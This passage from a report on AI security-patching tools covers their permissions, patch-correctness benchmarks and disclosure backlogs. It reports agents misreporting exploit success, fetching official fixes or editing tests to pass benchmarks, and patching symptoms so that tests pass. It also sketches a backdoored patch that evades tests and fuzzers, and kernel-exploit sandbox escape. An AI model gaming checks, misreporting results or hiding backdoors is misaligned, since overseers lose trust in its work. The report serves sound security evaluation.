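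The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal a year earlier. The measurement ended when the patch reached the competition service, which is about when the maintainers of a real project would start working on it.

### After the final

Kudu Dynamics and two open-source security organisations, OSTIF and ADA Logics, privately reported the real vulnerabilities to the maintainers. The systems played no part in this. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reports included the proofs of vulnerability and advice on how to fix each flaw, under an embargo of at most 90 days. Disclosure was still under way when the study appeared in 2026.

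In the final, the organisers decided which patches to accept. They had crashing inputs from seven independent teams and reviewers whose job was to check the results, which a maintainer rarely has. In a real project, somebody else has to make that decision, probably with one crashing input, the existing tests and whatever time they can spare, and the competition didn't test how well that works.

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside a further $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. The teams also had to release their systems as open source, but few outsiders could run them. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the released code and found that Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. Slides from OpenSSF Community Day (2026) call the released systems "largely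 unmaintained".

Chin and colleagues, who also belong to the group behind Atlantis, built OSS-CRS to solve this problem. The framework runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer, and OpenSSF has since welcomed it as a way to make them practical outside the competition. A user supplies a project's source code and a configuration file. OSS-CRS then runs each system in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own limits on memory, processor time and spending, and returns proofs of vulnerability and patches as files. It works with any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests more than 1,000 open-source projects by feeding them unusual inputs.

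To test the OSS-CRS framework, Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding components into it and ran them on eight real projects. Each run used half of a 32-core machine for up to 24 hours, with at most $50 for language models. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. A language model wrote a candidate patch for each bug, and OSS-CRS rebuilt the project, tried to reproduce the crash and ran the tests. The researchers then reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers.

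The small set of rights from the competition was also enough to write patches for current software, and people submitted the results. When Chin and colleagues wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, possibly with their own code, and confirmed a fourth. The other six reports had not yet received a response.

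## What access commercial and laboratory patching tools hold

The competition systems' output could reach real projects only if people sent it there. A company connects a commercial patching tool to its own repositories, however, and may ship the tool's patches to its customers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub each offer such a tool. None of their announcements includes permission for the tool to merge a patch into a customer's main code. The tools differ in their other rights and in how easily a customer can add more.

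### Tools that hand a patch to a developer

Google DeepMind's CodeMender began as a research project. Popa and Flynn used it to repair known flaws and also to add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler would insert size checks there. An attacker had earlier used a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, the same kind of flaw as libfolio's, to break into Apple devices. Adding annotations requires no more rights than fixing a single bug, but it can change many more lines, so reviewers have more to read.

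In July 2026 Google opened a preview of CodeMender to its cloud customers. The agent scans a repository for flaws and tests each one by attacking it. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these attacks run in sandboxes that the customer manages. The agent then writes a patch, and a second model checks whether the patch breaks anything else. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*, the developer receives the result as a diff, and no change reaches a repository without manual approval. CodeMender therefore has about the same rights as the competition systems, which can read code, run it in isolation, and propose patches, but its proposals go to someone who can put them into use.

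In November 2026, Google added human checks for when CodeMender writes files or runs commands on the machine where it works, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*. CodeMender may do either before it has a patch to show, so approving patches by hand doesn't cover them. Suppose a libfolio maintainer runs a patching agent on her own laptop, where she is logged in to GitHub. If the agent can run any command, it may be able to use her login to change the repository without submitting a patch to anyone.

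Google also sends CodeMender's patches to projects that did not request them. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that OSS-Fuzz would attach the patches to its reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive them automatically but can opt out, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Google engineers review each patch first, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a "temporary measure" for the beta phase. When this review ends, CodeMender's authority will grow even though its permissions stay the same, because only the maintainers will be left to stop a bad patch from entering the main code.

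OpenAI's Aardvark needs read access for as long as a customer uses it, because it scans each new change as well as the project's history. In March 2026 OpenAI built it into Codex, its coding agent, for business and education customers, under the name Codex Security. The company advertises "one-click patching", but a reviewed patch only becomes a pull request, which somebody still has to merge.

Anthropic has published less about Claude Security, which it released in beta to its Enterprise customers in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the tool scans a company's code and can generate proposed fixes. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, much faster than open-source maintainers were patching the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source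 fixes usually have to wait for volunteers. That seems right, but it also means the speed depended on who approved the patches, and Anthropic doesn't specify how closely anyone read them.

### GitHub's agent writes to a side branch

Copilot Autofix, the older of two similarly named GitHub tools, suggests a fix inside a pull request that a developer already has open. The developer can dismiss, edit or commit the suggestion, according to GitHub's *Found means fixed*. Copilot Autofix therefore needs only to read code and propose changes, because the developer uses their own access to commit them.

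Agentic Autofix does more of the work itself. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes what happens when someone assigns a security alert to Copilot, GitHub's AI agent. If the alert concerned libfolio's missing size check, the agent would look through the relevant files, write a fix, and rerun GitHub's CodeQL scanner, revising the fix if the alert remained. It would then open a draft pull request summarizing the change, usually within two to four minutes.

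GitHub normally creates a new branch for the Copilot cloud agent, with a name that begins "copilot/", and the agent can push changes only to that branch. It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. It runs in a sandbox with a firewall between it and the internet, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

GitHub has given its own agent narrower rights than its standard roles allow. Another company's agent may need the whole Write role to do the same work.

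Even with these narrow permissions, the agent can write to an existing pull request's branch, which may hold a colleague's work, if someone mentions Copilot in a comment on that pull request. If reviewers have already approved that work and the project keeps approvals valid after new commits, the agent's additions could be merged without review.

One way customers can loosen the arrangement is to let the agent start without being asked. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* explains how to run it on a schedule or in response to events, and a program can also assign security alerts to it. Automatic starts give the agent no new rights, but they can produce more pull requests than people planned to read.

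Many projects have workflows, automated jobs that run when code changes, and some of these have access to passwords and keys. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button. GitHub advises that person to be especially careful with changes to the workflow files themselves. A customer can switch this step off, which is riskier because code that Copilot wrote may then run in a job that holds the project's secrets before anyone has opened the pull request, even though Copilot's list of rights looks the same.

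In October 2026 Microsoft brought Agentic Autofix to Azure DevOps, its other service for hosting code. There the agent also proposes updates to vulnerable libraries that a project depends on. Jiang (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies*, writes that the customer's team still decides whether to merge. The agent also follows instructions in certain repository files, such as which function to use for checking input, so anyone who can edit those files can influence its patches.

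The table lists the rights each maker describes. "None announced" means the announcement mentions no further rights, though a customer may still be able to add some.

| Tool | Rights by default | What a customer can add | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeMender, preview | Read; run code in isolation; propose, as a diff | Local writes and commands, with human checks | A developer |
| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | Read; run code in isolation; propose, as a patch attached to a report | None announced | Google engineers for now, then the maintainers |
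| Aardvark, now Codex Security | Read, including every new change; run code in isolation; propose, after human review | None announced | A person, before the pull request |
| Claude Security | Read; propose | None announced | The customer, by a procedure that Anthropic doesn't describe |
| Copilot Autofix | Read; propose, inside an open pull request | No extra right needed, since the developer commits the fix | The developer |
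| Agentic Autofix | Read; run code in isolation; write to a side branch; propose, as a draft pull request | Automatic starts; workflows that run without a person's consent | A person reviews and merges |

No tool in the table has the right to approve, merge, build and release, or deploy.

### A flaw that came in with an accepted suggestion

In June 2026 a change that Copilot Autofix had helped to write introduced a vulnerability in a repository belonging to Snowflake, a data storage company. SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot* explains that the repository had a workflow that created a ticket in Snowflake's internal tracking system whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request. The workflow had stored the issue's title safely as data, but the new version pasted the title straight into a command and only then tried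 to clean it up. An attacker could therefore place a quotation mark in the title to end the text early and add their own commands.

The security firm Wiz was using its own AI agent to look for flaws in Snowflake's code, with Snowflake's permission. The agent wrote such a title. Its first attempt failed with a syntax error, which the agent used to correct the title. The second extracted a token that could read Snowflake's internal tickets, including some on security. Wiz reported the problem on June 23, five days after the change. Snowflake restored the old code the same day, replaced the token, and found that nobody except Wiz had used it.

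The change was made three weeks before the public preview of Agentic Autofix, so it was probably an ordinary suggestion that a developer accepted. The "co-authored" label also doesn't show how much of the change the tool wrote. But if the tool did write the faulty line, it needed only permission to suggest changes, because a developer accepted the suggestion. For five days, the faulty line let anyone who could open an issue run commands in Snowflake's workflow.

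In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, was asked who is responsible when an AI patch fixes one vulnerability but introduces another. He answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that "customers decide what gets merged". He is right about permissions, but the Snowflake case suggests that a customer can merge a change that no one understood.

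### How Patch the Planet divides the work

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help open-source maintainers, starting with projects such as curl, Python and Go. The program puts more people between the model and the project. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes work divided among models, engineers and maintainers.

The models do most of the searching. In one case, engineers set the goals, and in less than a day GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, built a complete setup for testing a program with unusual inputs. Trail of Bits estimates that its engineers would have needed at least several weeks. Another system searches other projects for flaws similar to those people have found in the past. Several agents judge the results, and the system passes the best-supported ones to an engineer.

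Trail of Bits engineers then check every security issue by hand. They reproduce it, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity rating. They also develop patches with the models' help and submit them in the form each project prefers. OpenAI says this checking is needed because its models still produce many false alarms. Maintainers decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaws.

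The models in this arrangement aren't even allowed to propose changes, which makes it one of the most restrictive in commercial use. It is also labour-intensive, since Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the first round. Even after experts check the findings, some can remain in doubt. By mid-June, curl's maintainers had confirmed only one of the issues on a Trail of Bits engineer's list, which was probably part of this project.

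Some of the work also affects the checks that later patches must pass. Trail of Bits has expanded test suites and offers to improve projects' continuous integration. OpenAI also gives maintainers credits to use its models to automate their own work, including releases. A maintainer could choose to use these credits to build a system with far more access than the models have in Patch the Planet, and OpenAI's description doesn't rule this out.

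### The Linux run of October 2026

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI turned an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most cloud servers. The company was looking for privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user of a machine gain root access, meaning full control of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports the run in these steps:

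1. One group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. This left about 7 percent of more than 40 million lines.
2. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7 percent.
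4. Agents then attacked machines with the standard protections of a Linux distribution switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits, as well as 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information.
5. OpenAI grouped the root exploits that relied on the same flaw and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The system also wrote a patch for each one.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. By the time it published the results, OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws.

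Ten days after the start, the maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws in the official kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. More than half of the 948 were in none of these groups. OpenAI's patches may not account for all 61 fixes, because other researchers were reporting kernel flaws at the same time.

OpenAI had announced 24 such exploits for Linux when it launched Patch the Planet in June. The October figure is about forty times higher, though the two efforts may have differed in budget and method as well as model. In a separate test on a hardened version of the kernel, the system produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936. Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays people to break this kind of kernel, had accepted 26 from all participants in 2026.

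An early run shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on the agents' own reports. The agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but people who checked them found that 20 had gained root through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Checking only for root access would have passed all 200. But anyone who tested a patch with one of those 20 exploits could have rejected a correct patch, because fixing the assigned flaw wouldn't stop the attack. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

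The agents in the run read public Linux code and ran it on isolated machines, and people handled the proposals. The run did not require write access to Linux, yet the agents produced 948 ways to take over an ordinary Linux machine. Restricting write access protects the kernel's code from such a system, but it does not stop people from stealing or misusing the exploits.

The results also matter for sandbox design. Many sandboxes share a kernel with the machine they run on, so an agent that can exploit the kernel might be able to break out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and gaining root inside it doesn't by itself give control of the host. CodeMender's customers can now choose between a sandbox at the operating system level and an isolated virtual machine, and the virtual machine looks safer for an agent that writes and runs exploits.

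### Automatic merging and the word "autonomous"

A customer can remove human review even if the toolmaker included it. Once a patch is in a pull request, the customer's own rules apply, and on GitHub those rules can allow the patch to merge automatically without human approval. However, GitHub requires a person to review and merge drafts from its own agent.

Updates to dependencies, the outside libraries that a project uses, change which outside code the project will run. Automatic merging is tempting because the visible change is often a single version number, and a reviewer may feel that there is nothing to review. Some projects still leave merging to people, including curl, which accepts changes from two update bots.

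The CodeMender preview requires manual approval, although makers' advertising can give the impression that machines already do the merging. Google presents CodeMender as a step towards "self-healing" software development, in which code is "autonomously secured, validated, and patched", but that is a hope for the future. Google Cloud also sells CodeMender as part of a larger security product, AI Threat Defense. In *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform*, The Decoder asks how companies will cope with errors when the system "changes live code on its own". The advertising makes that a fair question, but CodeMender's documented settings don't let it change live code without approval.

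Google's own code may be the exception. Google's white paper *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) describes "24/7 autonomous patching workflows" that keep human review, and agents that carry out workflows independently while people supervise at a high level. Someone who supervises a workflow may never read a particular patch. Google doesn't specify whether human review means approving every patch before it enters the code, checking a sample, or stepping in when something goes wrong, so it's unclear how much authority the agents have.

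*Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that Google's agents scan every change to hundreds of millions of lines of infrastructure code, and that this stops hundreds of vulnerabilities a month from reaching the code base or running systems. It describes patching as part of the same process.

Google's white paper mentions another safeguard, automatically detecting and reversing any patch that degrades a service. This should work well for a patch that makes a server crash or slow down. But a patch that leaves the original vulnerability open or adds a new one may not disrupt the service, in which case nothing would trigger the reversal.

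## What tests can show about a patch

Google's CodeMender, GitHub's Agentic Autofix and the competition systems all check their own patches before handing them over. A project that merges patches automatically may rely on these checks alone. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. A correct patch removes the cause of the vulnerability and keeps the software's intended behaviour.

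Suppose an agent patches libfolio to refuse any scan larger than one megabyte. If the researcher's malicious scan exceeds that limit and the project's test letters are all small, the patch stops the crash and passes every test. But a smaller malicious scan still overruns the memory, and the hospital can no longer open long letters.

### Two patches for one crash

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a real bug in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's `range` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which may be numbers or strings (pieces of text). The function checked whether both endpoints were strings by doing arithmetic on internal codes for their types, but this check mistook some pairs of different types for two strings. For example, the call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second endpoint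 is an empty list, crashed PHP because it tried to read a string that wasn't there.

PHP's maintainers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the arithmetic and adds a check just before PHP reads the strings, raising an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP's designers allow calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP should convert the string '0' to a number and return a list of numbers. The maintainers' patch does this, while the defensive one raises an error. Of the tests in the study, only the one the maintainers added with their fix gives different results for the two patches.

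Le and colleagues at Northwestern University collected 112 past bugs like this from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, using only bugs whose official fix came with a new or changed test. They gave an agent a description of each bug and the code from before the fix. They then rebuilt the project with the agent's patch, ran the proof of vulnerability ten times, and ran the existing tests, followed by the maintainers' new test. They compared three of Anthropic's models.

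| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones.

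The last column only approximates the share of correct patches. A new test can be so narrow that it fails a good patch that handles the problem differently. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, note that such tests often reflect where the developers located the cause and how they preferred to fix it. A test can also miss a mistake. Le and colleagues recommend treating the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality.

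They also argue that a patch that stops the known crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong. If attackers are already sending hospitals the researcher's scan, a patch that blocks only that scan is worth having for a few days, as long as nobody closes the bug report.

### The same gap with newer models

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study at the University of Maryland, found a similar gap. It tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ code. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1 percent of the tasks but solved only 45.3 percent, because a solution also had to stop related crashes and leave normal behaviour unchanged. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, stopped 97.2 percent of the crashes and solved 59.2 percent of the tasks. When its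 spending limit was raised from $5 to $25 per task, it still solved only 61.5 percent.

These flaws were harder than average. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix was in some other function. One of their examples, from an older set of flaws, is in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language:

1. mruby's compiler should pack the arguments of a function call into a list when there are 15 or more. A wrong number in the code made it skip this step for one kind of call.
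2. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program counted 15 arguments, expected a list, and read memory that it shouldn't have.
3. The crash report named this second part, so the agent added a check there that the value really was a list. The known crash stopped.
4. Other routines that read arguments still had no such check and could still crash. If the first argument happened to be a list, mruby took it for the whole set of arguments and computed a wrong answer without any error.

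The mruby developers corrected the number in the compiler. For the harder flaws, Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the other checks, and 41 of them guarded against the symptom rather than fixing the cause.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports worse results. The company's research group, Off-by-1 Labs, chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Fixing each one required changes in several places. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to patch each vulnerability, under three system configurations and nine prompts. The researchers discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked for the published fix, and sorted the other 6,080 into five categories.

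Only 26.0 percent of the patches fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Most of these, 49.3 percent of all patches, left some route open to attackers, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

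More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were still fragile, and 1Password counts only 17 percent of all patches as robust. For example, in Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, attackers could send text that the library executed as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which blocked the known attack but kept the component that executes commands. A proper fix replaces that component with a restricted one.

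The researchers had expected more than 67 percent. The 26 percent they found is an average over prompts they chose, some of which deliberately contained wrong information. The rate was 31 percent with correct information and 15 percent with incorrect information about the cause or the fix. Critics also told 1Password that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the agents back. The 6,080 attempts give precise results for the six flaws tested, but they can't establish how often AI patches fail in general, especially since the rates varied a lot between flaws.

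### Wrong patches that passed every check in the AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues ran two patching agents on the competition's 63 planted flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside Atlantis. Both agents ran on a model from early 2025. In the competition itself, 16 percent of patches from Atlantis and 21 percent from Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, were wrong.

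The rejected patches failed in several ways. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges. Some agents dealt with an endless loop by adding a fixed limit on repetitions, without fixing what kept the loop going. A patch for a library that unpacks archives rewrote the links inside an archive, when it should only have checked that they didn't point somewhere dangerous. Another introduced a memory leak.

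Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* retested the same 63 flaws with newer agents and found steady progress, but it ran each configuration only once because people had to review the patches.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether system design also matters by comparing a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent, a team of agents, and Claude Code on 19 of the competition's Java flaws. Claude Code repaired 16, and the best of the specialised designs repaired 13. The paper counts a patch as correct if it stops the crash and passes the functional tests, which this report calls plausible. Claude Code therefore produced more plausible patches, but some of the 16 may be wrong.

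Claude Code's lead has been attributed to its general-purpose tools, which let it adapt to different kinds of flaw. These gave it more ways to search and run code on a test machine, but it did not need permission to merge or deploy patches.

### Answers left within the agent's reach

A patching score also depends on what the agent could read. Le and colleagues found three cases in which Claude Code obtained the answer.

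In the first case, the researchers had left web search on, as it is by default. The agent began by fetching four web pages about a flaw in a compression package, and the fourth was the official fix. In the second, the test setup contained the project's full history, and the bug description mentioned an earlier, similar bug. The agent looked up how the developers had fixed that bug and followed their fix almost line for line. In the third, an early version of the setup had the agent look for its build instructions in a folder that also held the official patch, and the agent submitted identical code. The agent had full control of its test machine, but it needed only read access to that folder to get the patch.

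An agent working on libfolio should look through the project's history, as a human developer would. But nobody has written a fix for a newly discovered flaw, so if a test contained the fix, its score will be too high to show how well the agent can patch new flaws.

An agent may also have seen the fix in training. On an older set of 300 public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about 25 percent of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. This doesn't prove that the models remembered the developers' fixes, since some fixes, such as a size check, can be written in only a few ways. To make memory less useful, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. Close matches then dropped to almost none. *EviRepair* (2026), a newer evaluation, cuts agents off from the network and hides the tests from them.

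Giving an agent basic information also changes its scores. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72 to 92 percent, but the share of its patches that passed the maintainers' new tests rose only from 28 to 36 percent. In Go projects, giving the agent the proof of vulnerability as a readable program raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4 to 95.2 percent and the share of patches that passed the new tests from 41.9 to 48.4 percent. Being able to reproduce a crash evidently helps an agent stop it, but does much less to help it work out what the developers intended.

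Mistakes in the test setup can lower a score too. In one case, Claude Code wrote a correct fix but also edited a test file. The maintainers' new test then no longer fitted into that file, so the setup recorded a failure. Le and colleagues also reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets and found four that run a project's tests after the agent could have edited or deleted them. Agent A got its faulty size check into libfolio because it, too, could change the tests before they ran. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests that buyers ask a vendor whether its agent had internet access or the project's history during the test, and whether the score counted anything beyond the crash.

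### Five automatic checks

**Replaying the proof of vulnerability** shows whether one known input still crashes the program. Some crashes are intermittent, so a single replay may not be enough. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge appeared only on the second run, and the organisers ran each proof 100 times. Even repeated replays test only that input, and the mruby patch would pass every time.

**Regression tests** are the tests a project already has, and they detect damage to behavior its developers thought to test. They take little effort to run, but Le and colleagues' figures suggest they miss most subtle damage. The maintainers' new tests detected much more of it, but a project that has just learned of a flaw doesn't have them yet and may never write any. *cve bench*, a small set of patching tasks, was meant to grade patches with the maintainers' tests, but its developer soon found that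 many security fixes come without any.

**Fuzzing** means running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. After a patch, it can find other ways to trigger the same flaw. Shen and colleagues spent ten minutes varying each proof of vulnerability and another ten on broader fuzzing. The first step typically produced 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the second produced four. Codex's pass rate fell from 97.2 percent with the original input alone to 81.7 percent when the new inputs were included. But a fuzzer reaches only some of the paths through a program, and it usually detects only crashes. It would miss a patch that draws the wrong image on the doctor's screen, or one that lets a clerk open another department's files.

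**Comparing the program's output** before and after the patch can detect the wrong image. A maintainer could run a thousand ordinary letters through both versions of libfolio and compare the results. In PatchBench, this check exposed many patches that had passed every other check. For example, Claude Code's patch stopped an overflow in a library for 3D models, but the patched library returned a different number of surfaces. Codex wrote 18 patches that failed only this check, and the researchers read them and found that all 18 were wrong.

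However, Shen and colleagues compared each patch with a version of the program that they had already repaired correctly, whereas a maintainer has only the vulnerable version. A correct patch is sometimes meant to change the output, for example by making libfolio reject files that it used to open by luck, so somebody has to decide which differences are intended.

**A second model acting as judge** can read a patch and assess whether it addresses the cause. This is the only one of the five checks that could reject the mruby patch without an input that exposes the problem. Atlantis and two other finalists used one, and so does CodeMender. But a judge can misread the code as the first model did, particularly if both are the same model. It's also hard to know how much the judges contributed. Artiphishell, a finalist that combined a judge with five minutes of fuzzing, had no wrong patches, but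 Zhang and colleagues think this partly reflects strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

Combining several checks helps, but some faulty patches still pass. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed all of PatchBench's checks, none of which uses a model as judge. About 7 percent of those from Codex and from Atlantis left part of the bug's cause in place.

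### Why passing tests says little about a deliberate change

Tests try a program on a sample of its possible inputs. Suppose a patched libfolio mishandles a fraction p of ordinary letters, and the maintainers try n letters chosen at random from those that hospitals receive. The chance that every one of them opens properly is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand and n is 3,000, this comes to about 5 percent. So after 3,000 letters without a problem, the maintainers can be fairly confident that the patch fails on fewer than one ordinary letter in a thousand, which is useful evidence about accidental errors.

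Passing tests are good evidence that a patch will work in real use only if the test inputs resemble real ones and nobody has fitted the patch to those particular inputs. Coding agents routinely break the second condition, because they run the tests, read the failures and revise the patch until everything passes. They may also write the tests themselves, and then the same misunderstanding of the bug can end up in both the patch and the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of earlier research, cites an experiment with two older models that checked their patches against AI-written tests. Of the patches that passed, 50 of 229 from one model and 58 of 176 from the other failed tests that the researchers had held back. The held-back tests revealed these errors only because the models couldn't see those tests and revise their patches to pass them.

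Held-back tests help less against a patch that someone has designed to pass any test. Such a patch could add the missing size check to libfolio but skip it whenever eight particular bytes appear in the header. A random header would contain those bytes about once in 18 quintillion tries, so the patch would almost certainly pass a billion random scans. The formula still holds, because the patch works on nearly every letter, but an attacker doesn't choose letters at random and needs to send only one scan with those bytes. A machine-checked proof could cover every possible input, but only if somebody can state exactly what libfolio should do.

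Some fuzzers look for such constants in the code and would try these eight bytes. The patch could get past them by scrambling the header before comparing it. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge hid two of the flaws they planted in curl behind similar steps, one using encryption. None of the seven finalists found either flaw, nor did fuzzing by Zhang and colleagues.

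## Human approval and its capacity

Tests miss some wrong patches, so most projects also want a person to approve a change before it enters the main code. Approval protects a project only if that person can independently refuse the change. An approval given as a formality looks the same in the repository's history, but the patch would have been merged regardless of its contents.

Suppose a maintainer receives an agent's patch for a heap buffer overflow in libfolio. She needs time to read it and enough understanding of how the decoder reserves memory to tell a good limit from a bad one. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the result of opening a few hundred old letters that the agent never saw. And she has to be free to reject the patch, which is harder if her manager counts merged patches.

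People who fix a flaw by hand come to understand it partly by writing the fix. In Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder* (2025), Stenberg explains that curl's security team, then seven people, works out a first patch with the reporter partly to make sure everyone understands the problem. A maintainer who receives a finished patch has to gain that understanding by reading.

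*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They wanted credible validation and a person who would answer for the change. But they said they would carry out much the same checks on both kinds, and the survey did not observe how they actually reviewed code.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

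In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

On May 22 Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 included 175 that the model had rated as serious but nobody had checked. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

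Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still inside the 90-day window in its disclosure policy. Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that projects had released without a public advisory. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who already had too much.

The totals for all severities show how the backlog grew. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

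| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. The 90-day window can no longer explain much of this gap, because every report Anthropic had sent by May 22 was more than five months old in November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those first 1,596 reports, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40 percent of them. Some of the early reports were wrong or repeated others, and Anthropic may still be missing unannounced fixes, so the actual fix rate is probably somewhat higher than the table suggests.

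Most of the candidates never reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

### The dispute over the November figures

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, thinks the Glasswing project has failed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares the project's 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, only 15 more than in September. The ledger also marks more than 1,650 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

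Dividing 217 by 37,966 understates the patch rate, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The ledger's 217 is also much lower than the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the ledger identifies a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, so its entries may lag behind the fixes. Even the dashboard's 629 patches are only about 12 percent of the 5,087 reports, which is still a low rate.

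Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity instead reads the duplicates as flaws that somebody else found and fixed while Anthropic's reports waited. The definition answers his objection, but Anthropic is open to a different one because it admits that it had already reported many of the duplicates.

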